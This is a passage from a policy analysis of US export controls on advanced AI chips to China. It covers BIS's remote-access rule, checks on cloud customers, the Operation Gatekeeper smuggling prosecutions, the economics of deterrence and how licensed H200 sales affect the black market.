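| Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No | Yes |
| American-owned data center in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No | No, but exporters must report |
| Japanese-owned data center in Japan, renting 500 H200s to Tencent | No | No |
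| Japanese-owned data center in Japan, renting 5,000 H200s to Tencent | Generally no | Yes |

No official has to approve the sale of chips going to Japan unless someone in the transaction knows about the Chinese customers. BIS therefore depends more on the provider's honesty in Japan than in Malaysia.

The customer requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these don't pose the same threat. The exemption could be very valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on a recommender system. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because a B200 used for a recommender system can also be used to train a language model.

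### Reactions and open questions

BIS issued the 132-page rule as an "interim final rule," which took effect without the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster says some of the changes were unexpected and have major implications for many industries. It advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

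BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which surprised people in Washington. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to judge the applications and answer companies' questions about wording it didn't choose.

Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, and the people and companies involved could be added to the Entity List. To avoid those penalties, a government may need to monitor its own cloud companies' customers, which export rules had not previously required it to do.

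Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." This threat matters to a cloud company that wants to buy more chips every year, but one that already has all the chips it needs could keep its Chinese tenant and accept the restrictions, unless BIS also treats the continued service as a violation.

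It is also unclear whether BIS will apply the limit to each Chinese customer at a site or to all of them combined. Its explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies." If the limit applies to each customer separately, ten unrelated companies could each rent 750 H200s from one data center without a license. Two such customers would exceed the limit if BIS adds them together. Adding them together fits the word "aggregate" better and would close this gap.

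Another gap is in the United States itself. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia that have never left the United States. American authorities can at least obtain records more easily from an American provider than from a foreign one.

The limit also applies only to how many chips a customer can use at once, so a customer could use 750 H200s continuously for a year without exceeding it. In about five and a half months, those chips could do as much computing as 2,048 similar chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, could do in two months. The limit would slow down a developer of larger models much more, but it does little to stop a military laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips. The rule is therefore better at limiting China's total computing power than at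 controlling which Chinese organizations get it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate the rental itself. It would extend the export control law, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to remote access. Its definition covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This could include a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia.

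The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that he brought it to the floor on January 12, 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed it 369 to 22, and in March it was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee.

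The bill would not restrict any rental until BIS wrote rules on which chips, customers and uses need a license. Senator McCormick's office (2025) describes the Senate version with the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center, for which the Commerce Department "can require a license."

McCormick also said that under existing law, BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models remotely. The November rule works around this by regulating the movement of the chips and later changes in their use, both of which BIS already controls. This approach is probably legally sound for new shipments, but less so for a data center that bought its chips lawfully years ago and simply signs a new customer. A company challenging the rule could quote McCormick. Passing the bill would remove most of that doubt.

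### Three ways to check a customer

Avellar and Grunewald rate several checks that exporters, cloud companies or independent auditors could make. These ratings, like their ratings of location checks, are their own judgments.

| Check | What it can reveal | Rating | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing ownership | A barred parent company or owner | Medium | A client with no ownership stake |
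| Matching use to business | A customer that has no obvious need for so many chips | Low | A front company with a plausible business |
| Auditing allotted capacity | How much computing power each customer gets | Medium | The purpose of the work and the real user |

To trace ownership, the seller or cloud company collects the customer's registration number, shareholders, subsidiaries and senior executives. It compares them with US lists of barred parties, often using commercial software that searches company filings. The results depend on the quality of the software's data, and owners can hide behind several layers of companies. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method works before a sale but not for continuing surveillance, since a company can change owners the following month.

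Ownership checks can also miss Chinese companies that use the chips. Tencent, ByteDance and others have invested in offshore cloud partners, mainly in Singapore, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. Suppose a Chinese company owns 20% of a Singaporean cloud provider and rents 90% of its chips. The provider's headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, so an ownership search may find nothing that requires a license. The provider's customer contracts would show who benefits from the chips.

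Even those contracts may name someone other than the final user. Tencent reportedly deals with Datasection through a third party, which would be Datasection's direct customer. The November rule covers indirect access, but a provider has to ask its customer who the final user is and then find a way to verify the answer. It could ask for the customer's own contracts, or check whether the engineers logging in work for the company that pays the bill.

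An auditor can check whether a customer's use of the chips fits its business. The customer first declares what it does, what it will run and where, and the auditor compares this with company registries, annual reports and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory whose unusually large use of computing power would be a reason to ask questions. But a smuggler or military buyer can set up a company whose supposed business explains the demand, such as an AI start-up.

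The check is also weak for the largest customers. ByteDance and Tencent develop AI models and run huge online services, so almost any order would fit their business. Asking which users inside or behind these companies will get the chips would be more useful.

An audit of allotted capacity relies on the cloud company's own records. Providers record how many chips each customer reserves and for how long, because they charge for them. The total work can be estimated as follows:

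operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s for 60 days and runs them at 40% of each chip's peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second. The chips perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. If the provider knows only that the share of peak speed is between 20% and 60%, its estimate would range from about 1 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴.

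Auditors enforcing the November rule can avoid this uncertainty because the rule limits capacity. The 1,000 H200s have a total TPP of 15.8 million, which is over the limit however heavily the customer uses them. An auditor only needs to know how many chips the provider assigned to Chinese companies, and can check that number against the bills and the site's electricity use. A provider that hides a large customer has to explain why chips it reported as idle are using so much power.

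A customer can still divide its work among several providers. Ten providers could each rent 750 H200s to the same Chinese company, giving it 7,500 chips without any provider exceeding the limit, as long as the data centers are not linked. Training one large model across ten unconnected clouds would be difficult, but smaller experiments and users' requests are easy to split up. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. Cloud companies might resist giving competitors information about their best customers, so a regulator or auditor may have to collect it.

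None of this shows what the customer is computing. A military simulation and a commercial chatbot can keep the same number of chips busy for two months. Power and network records may help distinguish training from running an exempt recommender system, because social media use rises and falls during the day while a training run is steadier. But companies also train their recommenders, sometimes on thousands of chips, which can look much like training a language model. To tell them apart reliably, an auditor would probably have to see the software or the finished model, which customers would likely consider trade secrets.

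A change of purpose after approval is just as hard to spot. A customer that declares a recommender system in January can begin training a language model in March without changing its name, owner or number of chips. Regular reports would at least make the customer repeat its declaration, and a false declaration could help prosecutors later. BIS could also require, as a condition of a license, spot checks of what a few large customers are running.

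Small users will remain the hardest to catch. Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power. Since 2025, BIS has warned that Americans may need a license to help train a model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organization headquartered in China. This requirement has no minimum size, but it depends on someone at the cloud company knowing what the model is for.

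### Renting is easier to stop than to see

A seller state can cut off access to rented chips quickly, because a cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes. It loses this power when it sells the chips, since the buyer keeps them after a cut-off. Even with rented chips, the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded.

But the cloud company has to be willing to close the account. If Datasection's reported customer is worth more than $1.2 billion, dropping it could seriously damage the business. A large provider with thousands of customers can more easily afford to lose one. BIS might look first at cloud companies that depend on a single customer, since they have the most reason to hide its identity and keep serving it.

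Rentals also leave fewer official records than licensed sales. A rental may leave only a contract and usage logs, both held by a private company abroad. The November rule should create more records, because large rentals now need licenses and chips bound for five countries usually need them too. But it won't do so when a provider lies about its customers or keeps its rentals below the licensing threshold.

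Closing the rental route could push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips, but those chips could not quickly replace large rentals. Matching the TPP of ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would take about 118,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or about 30% of Huawei's reported production target for 2025. The effect could be larger over several years, because guaranteed big customers would help Huawei pay for new production and better software.

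Smuggling is the other alternative. To replace ByteDance's cluster, smuggling would have to increase by about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. ByteDance and Tencent have a strong reason not to try it, since they could lose their H200 licenses and other American technology if caught. Smaller developers have less to lose and may be more tempted. If many of them turn to smugglers, the black-market price of Blackwells should rise after the February deadline, although a rise could also have other causes.

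BIS could reduce both effects by approving some large rentals on strict terms. Because it reviews applications case by case, it could require a provider to name the final users, report each Chinese customer's capacity every month, admit auditors at short notice and cut off access when told to. Inspectors in Malaysia would not need permission from China's Ministry of Commerce. Such a rental would give officials more control over who uses the chips than selling H200s to the same company in China, but it could add more to China's total computing power, because the customer would probably be renting Blackwells.

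## Enforcing old rules while selling under new ones

License conditions deter only people who expect to lose something by breaking them. US officials can seize chips, fine companies, imprison people and cut firms off from American technology. But the main smuggling cases concern exports made before 2026, when sellers could expect BIS to refuse a license. Prosecutors must now argue those cases while the government approves sales of some of the same chips.

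### From a tip to a penalty

An export case usually begins with a tip or something odd in the records, such as a declaration that describes a pallet of AI servers as cheap computer parts. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement investigates, often with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. If the goods are still in the United States, agents can detain them while they check whether the exporter needed a license, and the government can later seize them permanently.

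BIS can then bring a civil case itself, send the evidence to the Justice Department for prosecution, or do both over the same shipment. In a civil case, BIS only has to show that a violation happened, even if it was a mistake. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, meaning they knew the conduct was unlawful.

Putting a company on the Entity List takes less proof than either. A committee of officials from several departments can list a foreign company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it threatens national security or may do so later.

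| Measure | Maximum | Effect on someone in China |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Loss of the goods | None once the goods have arrived |
| Civil penalty | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger | BIS can impose it but may be unable to collect |
| Prosecution under the export control law | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation | Little, unless the defendant travels |
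| Prosecution for smuggling | 10 years in prison | Little, unless the defendant travels |
| Entity List | A license requirement, with refusal likely | Lawful suppliers stop selling |

A court can also fine a convicted company up to twice its gross gain from the crime.

Prosecutors generally have five years from the offense to bring charges, and BIS has five years to begin a civil case. A court can pause the criminal deadline for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from a foreign government. If an inspector finds out in 2032 that servers left a Malaysian data center in 2026, it may be too late to bring either kind of case.

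Having defendants in China is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the passage of time. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and even a Chinese company that defends itself in an American court can delay a verdict for years. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei and three affiliates in November on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations. Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer in connection with the case in 2018. Huawei, which has meanwhile become Nvidia's main Chinese rival, says it will appeal.

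Other cases never reach a verdict. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department cannot bring the charges again.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* lists the charges and the sums. The Wire China, a news magazine, has published a fuller account based on the court papers.

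Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, did much of the buying through a shell company, Hao Global. Starting in October 2024, he agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the server builder Lenovo. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in several Asian countries, and more than $50 million in wire transfers came from China.

Hsu's first order met little resistance. He paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was American, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina that November and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

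The second order, worth $55.6 million, was for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s for a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global. Hsu told Lenovo that an AI company in Thailand would use the chips. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first batch, whose shipping papers misdescribed the goods.

The network then began using warehouses around New York. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company there, of directing workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN." Investigators found five shipments of relabeled chips. They say the exporters declared the chips as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, from where they probably went on to China.

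In May 2025, agents learned of pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent two days later, and agents quietly removed the chips soon afterward. The smugglers apparently believed thieves had taken them. On May 20, someone affiliated with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom but wanted a team to inspect the chips first.

Benlin Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data center company. Prosecutors allege he organized the inspection team and agreed to tell its members not to say the goods were going to China. On May 27, federal investigators watched on surveillance cameras as the team opened the boxes. An affiliate of the network then wired the $1 million to an account the government controlled. When the smugglers came back with three trucks the next day, BIS detained the chips again.

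Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on October 10, 2025. Agents arrested Yuan on November 28 and Gong on December 3, and both have pleaded not guilty. In all, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, almost a third of the $160 million.

The court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part. Lenovo told The Wire China that the deal was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. But *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources." An order for $160 million of AI chips from such a company was reason to ask for more than a signed assurance.

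### Prosecuting the sale of a chip that is now on sale

On the day of the Gatekeeper announcement, Ganjei told reporters that the gap between the smuggled chips and the less powerful ones approved for export was like "the difference between shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet," according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Hours after the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

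Trump's decision did not make the earlier exports legal. Courts judge an export by the rules in force when it happened. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute violations of a price regulation it had since revoked. BIS has not even revoked the rule that Hsu broke. The January 2026 rule changed how officials review applications, but exporting an H200 to China still requires a license, so what Hsu admitted doing would still be a crime today.

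Even supporters of legal sales have a practical reason to keep prosecuting smugglers, because customers who can safely buy from them have no need to accept BIS's conditions. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, also told CyberScoop that smuggled chips disappear into unknown uses "with zero accountability."

The new policy can still help the defense. Prosecutors do not have to prove that an H200 in China is dangerous, but jurors may be reluctant to convict someone for selling a chip that the president has decided to sell. Liz Cannon, who once supervised export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that Trump's remarks did not change the policy at the time, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The fake labels may be even better evidence,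 because a seller who believes a shipment is legal has little reason to hide its contents.

The policy change has also complicated the case before trial. Lawyers for one of the two men argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House material. He had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they did not. The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the order on June 15, the day the trial had been due to start, in one paragraph of an order delaying the trial.

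The reversal was probably right, because what the White House was considering in late 2025 has little bearing on what Gong and Yuan knew that May. But the dispute shows how a policy change can give defendants leverage, since a government that wants to keep its negotiations with Beijing private might drop a case to avoid disclosing them.

The policy could also matter at sentencing, when a judge can consider how much a violation threatened national security. A defendant can argue that a chip the government lets Tencent buy poses little threat. Prosecutors can answer that officials had a chance to vet Tencent but not the company in Shenzhen. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026. He pleaded guilty two months before the policy changed, so his plea does not test any of these arguments. By mid-June the case had produced two convictions, his and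 his company's, and no trial.

The damage to the government's public message is harder to measure. Aaron Zelinsky, another former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls." A warehouse worker deciding whether to report a suspicious pallet, or a salesperson deciding whether to question a customer, might conclude that the rules no longer matter much.

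### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler ships a $100 million cargo and expects a $20 million profit. If caught, the smuggler loses the cargo and pays the maximum civil penalty of twice its value, for a total of $300 million. Smuggling stops paying when the chance of being caught rises above:

profit ÷ (profit + loss if caught) = 20 ÷ (20 + 300) = 6.25%

At that rate, a smuggler earns $300 million from 15 successful cargoes and loses it all when the sixteenth is caught. Catching one cargo in 16 would therefore eliminate the profit, if every smuggler who was caught paid in full.

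Companies sometimes do pay the maximum penalty. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American chip equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to China's largest chip manufacturer, roughly twice the goods' value. But in 2023, the hard drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million over about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or 27% of their value. Both companies have American offices and assets and need to stay on good terms with BIS.

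The table applies different penalties to the same $100 million cargo. The fourth row uses Seagate's 27% and subtracts the $20 million profit, which the smuggler has already earned by delivering the chips.

| Outcome if caught | Loss | Smuggling stops paying above |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the cargo and pays twice its value | $300 million | 6.25% |
| Loses the cargo and pays twice the $20 million gain | $140 million | 12.5% |
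| Loses the cargo but is out of reach | $100 million | 16.7% |
| Has delivered the cargo and pays 27% of its value | $7 million | 74% |
| Has delivered the cargo and is out of reach | Nothing | Never |

In this calculation, a smuggler who has delivered the chips and stays in China loses nothing, however high Congress sets the fine. Of the measures in the table, only seizing the cargo before it leaves costs a smuggler in China money.

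The calculation leaves out prison, which probably frightens individuals more than fines do. In a gun-smuggling case in the same federal district as Gatekeeper, a judge sentenced a man to 63 months in prison but fined him only $5,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms*). A sentence that long is a strong deterrent for a broker in Houston, but it does little to deter the buyer in Shenzhen, who can look for another broker.

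One rough measure of how likely smugglers are to be caught is the share of smuggled chips that federal cases cover. Dennis counts eleven people charged in four federal cases since November 2025, over roughly $974 million in chips, servers and payments. At $35,000 a chip, about what Earthmade allegedly paid, that would be about 28,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to 449,000 smuggled chips, so the four cases cover about 6% of them. If all $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, rather than the $510 million worth Dennis counts, the share would be about 19%.

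Either figure would be close to or above the 6.25% threshold, yet the trade kept growing, probably because being caught usually costs smugglers much less than $300 million. Most of the chips in these cases had allegedly reached China before prosecutors brought charges, so the smugglers did not lose them. Some of the people who profited are abroad, and those in the United States may not be able to pay a fine of twice the cargo's value.

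Penalties for export violations are rising, and bills in Congress could raise the maximum fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Higher fines should make companies such as Lenovo and Super Micro check their customers more carefully. To deter people beyond the reach of any court, BIS needs to stop more shipments, which requires agents, data and tips.

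### BIS's money, staff and tips

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than double the $191 million it had in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources, and they describe its technology as outdated.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is 8% less than the request but still a large increase. The bill, Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began, so BIS started the year without the new money.

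The 25% charge on licensed chips might raise roughly $600 million on one quarter's sales, more than BIS's entire budget request. That money wouldn't automatically fund enforcement, because tariff revenue goes to the Treasury and BIS gets only what Congress appropriates.

BIS has also lost experienced people. The Wire China describes a steady exodus since the start of 2025 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress. BIS says it hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, which may be more than the number of people who left, but new officers need time to learn how to trace shipments through several countries.

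Better software could save some of that time. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform that would check companies' uploaded export documents for inconsistencies. The platform might not have caught Hsu's first shipment, because Lenovo's sale to him was domestic and required no export filing. BIS would have to combine export declarations with records of large domestic sales to notice that a company declaring exports of adapters had just bought $10.8 million of GPUs.

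Insiders can report smuggling that the documents don't show. Gong's alleged group chat had 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have reported the relabeling. Grunewald told The Wire China that BIS should be able to reward such tips, perhaps with a percentage of the penalty. A bipartisan bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. On a $200 million penalty, that would be $20 million to $60 million, more than a smuggler could afford to pay every worker to stay quiet.

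Rewards have two weaknesses. A reward set as a percentage of the fine is worth nothing if the smuggler is in China and never pays, so BIS would need to pay rewards from a common pool of penalties. Large rewards also attract weak or malicious tips, which take staff time to sort. Both problems seem manageable, and even one good tip can be very valuable. The tip in New Jersey led agents to the chips, the ransom and two of the defendants.

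### Export controls and the trade talks with Beijing

BIS can hire agents and still hold back on enforcement for diplomatic reasons. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat, said that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip," as Shepardson and Freifeld report. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, Commerce was holding off on listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks.

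The timing supports Meeks. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce at the end of October 2025. As part of the truce, the United States suspended for one year a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

The pause matters less for AI chips than the number of companies suggests, because exporting an H200 or a Blackwell to any buyer in China requires a license, whether or not the buyer is listed. But listing still affects H200 sales, because the January 2026 rule bars them to companies on the Entity List. A company that officials have flagged but BIS has not listed can still qualify for case-by-case review, unless it counts as a military end user. The pause also prevents BIS from listing Chinese companies that finance smuggling, which is the penalty best suited to them because it doesn't require an arrest.

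Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, replied that it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already listed. That is a reasonable priority for an agency short of staff, but it does not explain why BIS stopped listing new ones entirely. Even in a normal year, smugglers can set up new companies faster than BIS can list them.

Kessler had more trouble defending guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026, about overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why BIS had said that Chinese companies could keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said that companies without the required licenses should disclose the violation themselves. Few will do so if they can keep the chips by saying nothing. Huizenga called Kessler's answer a "circle" and wanted BIS to state plainly that the companies could not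 keep the chips.

More broadly, the administration replies that enforcement has become tougher. David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress in February that the government was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Applied Materials penalty, the new prosecutions and the November rule on remote access all support his claim. On November 20, Trump also promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

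Peters and Meeks can both be right. The government has punished American companies and arrested people in the United States while sparing Chinese companies a measure that might upset the trade talks. This leaves most of the risk with brokers and very little with their customers in China.

### Did denials of smuggling help Nvidia get its licenses?

In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had misled officials into approving chip sales to China. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that they cited two remarks he made to journalists in 2025, while Nvidia was seeking licenses. In one he said there was no evidence of diversion, and in the other he said that Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully."

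BIS's enforcement staff had little reason to believe Huang. He made the first remark in May 2025, the same month a BIS undercover agent was dealing with smugglers over a load of Nvidia chips. BIS had stopped another load in Atlanta three months earlier. If the officials who decided on licenses thought diversion was not happening, either BIS had failed to pass on what its agents knew or the White House had not asked.

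The senators' question still deserves an answer, because Trump himself decided to allow H200 sales and may have listened more to Huang than to BIS. Internal memos from late 2025 could show whether anyone relied on Huang's assurances. Statements in the license applications would matter more legally than remarks to reporters, since lying to BIS in an application is itself a violation.

### What Commerce told Nvidia about Megaspeed

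The government may also have failed to pass information to Nvidia. BIS can tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says that when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and was not the subject of such a letter (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*).

When Commerce requested Nvidia's Megaspeed records a month earlier, it hinted at a concern but did not forbid a sale or explain what investigators suspected. Letters to Nvidia and the other main suppliers would have stopped unlicensed sales without a public announcement.

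Investigators often have good reason to keep quiet, since a supplier might alert the target. That reason largely no longer applied by June 2025, when BIS agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect the criminal investigation in other ways, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner.

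BIS finally listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The evidence may have grown stronger by then, but the case had also become a national scandal. The listing covered companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so it did not end the pause on listing companies in China.

Both parties in Congress now want to know what the government told Nvidia. House members interviewed Huang for 11 hours on December 1. According to the Republicans' summary, he could not recall or did not know how Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. Meeks asked afterward why the administration had not told Nvidia about its security concerns.

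Senator Tim Scott ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had sent since January 2025. If BIS warned suppliers about other suspected smugglers but not Megaspeed, Lutnick will have to explain the exception. If it sent hardly any letters, suppliers may still be selling to other companies that BIS already suspects.

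## Whether legal sales shrink the black market or feed it

Arrests and fines make smuggling more expensive. Legal sales could reduce it by taking away the smugglers' customers, but they could also let smugglers hide their shipments among a large number of lawful ones.

### Four ways legal chips can affect smuggling

Under substitution, buyers who can get chips legally stop buying from smugglers. When Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, Tom's Hardware predicted that legal purchases would reduce Chinese companies' reliance on workarounds. If so, the black-market price of an H200 should fall once approved buyers receive their chips, and by more than the price of chips that remain barred.

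Replacing smuggled chips with licensed ones would not reduce China's total computing power. Suppose 100,000 licensed H200s arrive and half replace chips that would have been smuggled. Smuggling falls by 50,000 chips, but China still ends up with 50,000 more than it would have had. Buyers barred from legal sales might benefit for a while, because smugglers who lose customers to those sales may cut their prices.

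Legal sales may give smugglers cover by making unlawful shipments harder to spot. An investigator who finds an H200 in China now has to work out whether it is licensed. Smuggled Blackwells get no such cover, because BIS does not license them for China. BIS could also remove most of the cover for H200s by recording the serial number of each licensed unit when it enters the United States, which Tom's Hardware points out it must do before going to China. Officials could then treat any H200 missing from the list as smuggled. Good evidence of cover would be a court case in which smugglers used a licensed buyer's paperwork or slipped extra chips into a licensed shipment. The known cases mostly concern exports from before licensing began, so they cannot show whether smugglers now use legal sales as cover.

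Displacement happens when an approved company installs new H200s and passes its older chips to a user whom BIS would refuse. The January rule's conditions don't apply to the older chips, although transferring a controlled chip within China can itself require a license. A market for such chips already exists. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen in China who match buyers with sellers, and repair shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of barred GPUs. If displacement were common, used chips should get cheaper soon after H200 deliveries, or an approved company's old serial numbers should turn up at a barred organization.

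McGuire expects Chinese companies to use H200s at home and send more of their Chinese-made chips overseas, because the rule keeps American chips out of Chinese-owned data centers abroad.

Upgrading means that smugglers switch to stronger chips that are still barred, since few people will pay a premium for something they can buy legally. Smugglers do switch to stronger chips, but this is hard to attribute to legal sales because they move to newer chips whenever Nvidia releases them. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s, a recent Blackwell model, through systems linked to China Telecom's network, enough for four servers. The finding shows that barred chips had reached a state-owned company's network, but not that H200 licensing played a part. If H200 smuggling fell while Blackwell smuggling grew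 faster than before, that would be evidence that legal sales cause upgrading.

### A buyer's choice

Consider a Chinese AI company that BIS would approve. It can order licensed H200s, buy a smuggled B300 server or rent one. The table compares the cost per H100-equivalent, using reported prices and these assumptions:

- Each server holds eight chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a B300 as 2.5, the same as a B200.
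- A licensed H200 server costs $220,000 before the 25% charge. Tom's Hardware put the black-market price at about $330,000 in January 2026, 50% above Nvidia's list price for China.
- If the buyer bears the charge, it adds 25% to the price of the whole server. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* suggests that Nvidia could raise prices enough to pass the charge on.
- A dollar buys 6.83 yuan, the rate that Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) used in their Reuters report on B300 prices and rents.

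| Option | Price per server | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200, Nvidia bears the charge | $220,000 | $27,500 |
| Licensed H200, buyer bears the charge | $275,000 | $34,400 |
| Smuggled H200, January 2026 | $330,000 | $41,300 |
| Smuggled B300, late 2025 | $586,000 | $29,300 |
| Smuggled B300, April 2026 | $1.02 million | $51,200 |
| Smuggled B300, November 2026, highest asking price | $3.4 million | $170,000 |
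| Rented B300, April 2026 | $334,000 a year | $16,700 a year |

The November price comes from Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

In late 2025 a smuggled B300 cost about as much per unit of computing power as a licensed H200 would have. By April it cost 49% to 86% more, so a company that could get either had a good reason to prefer the legal chip.

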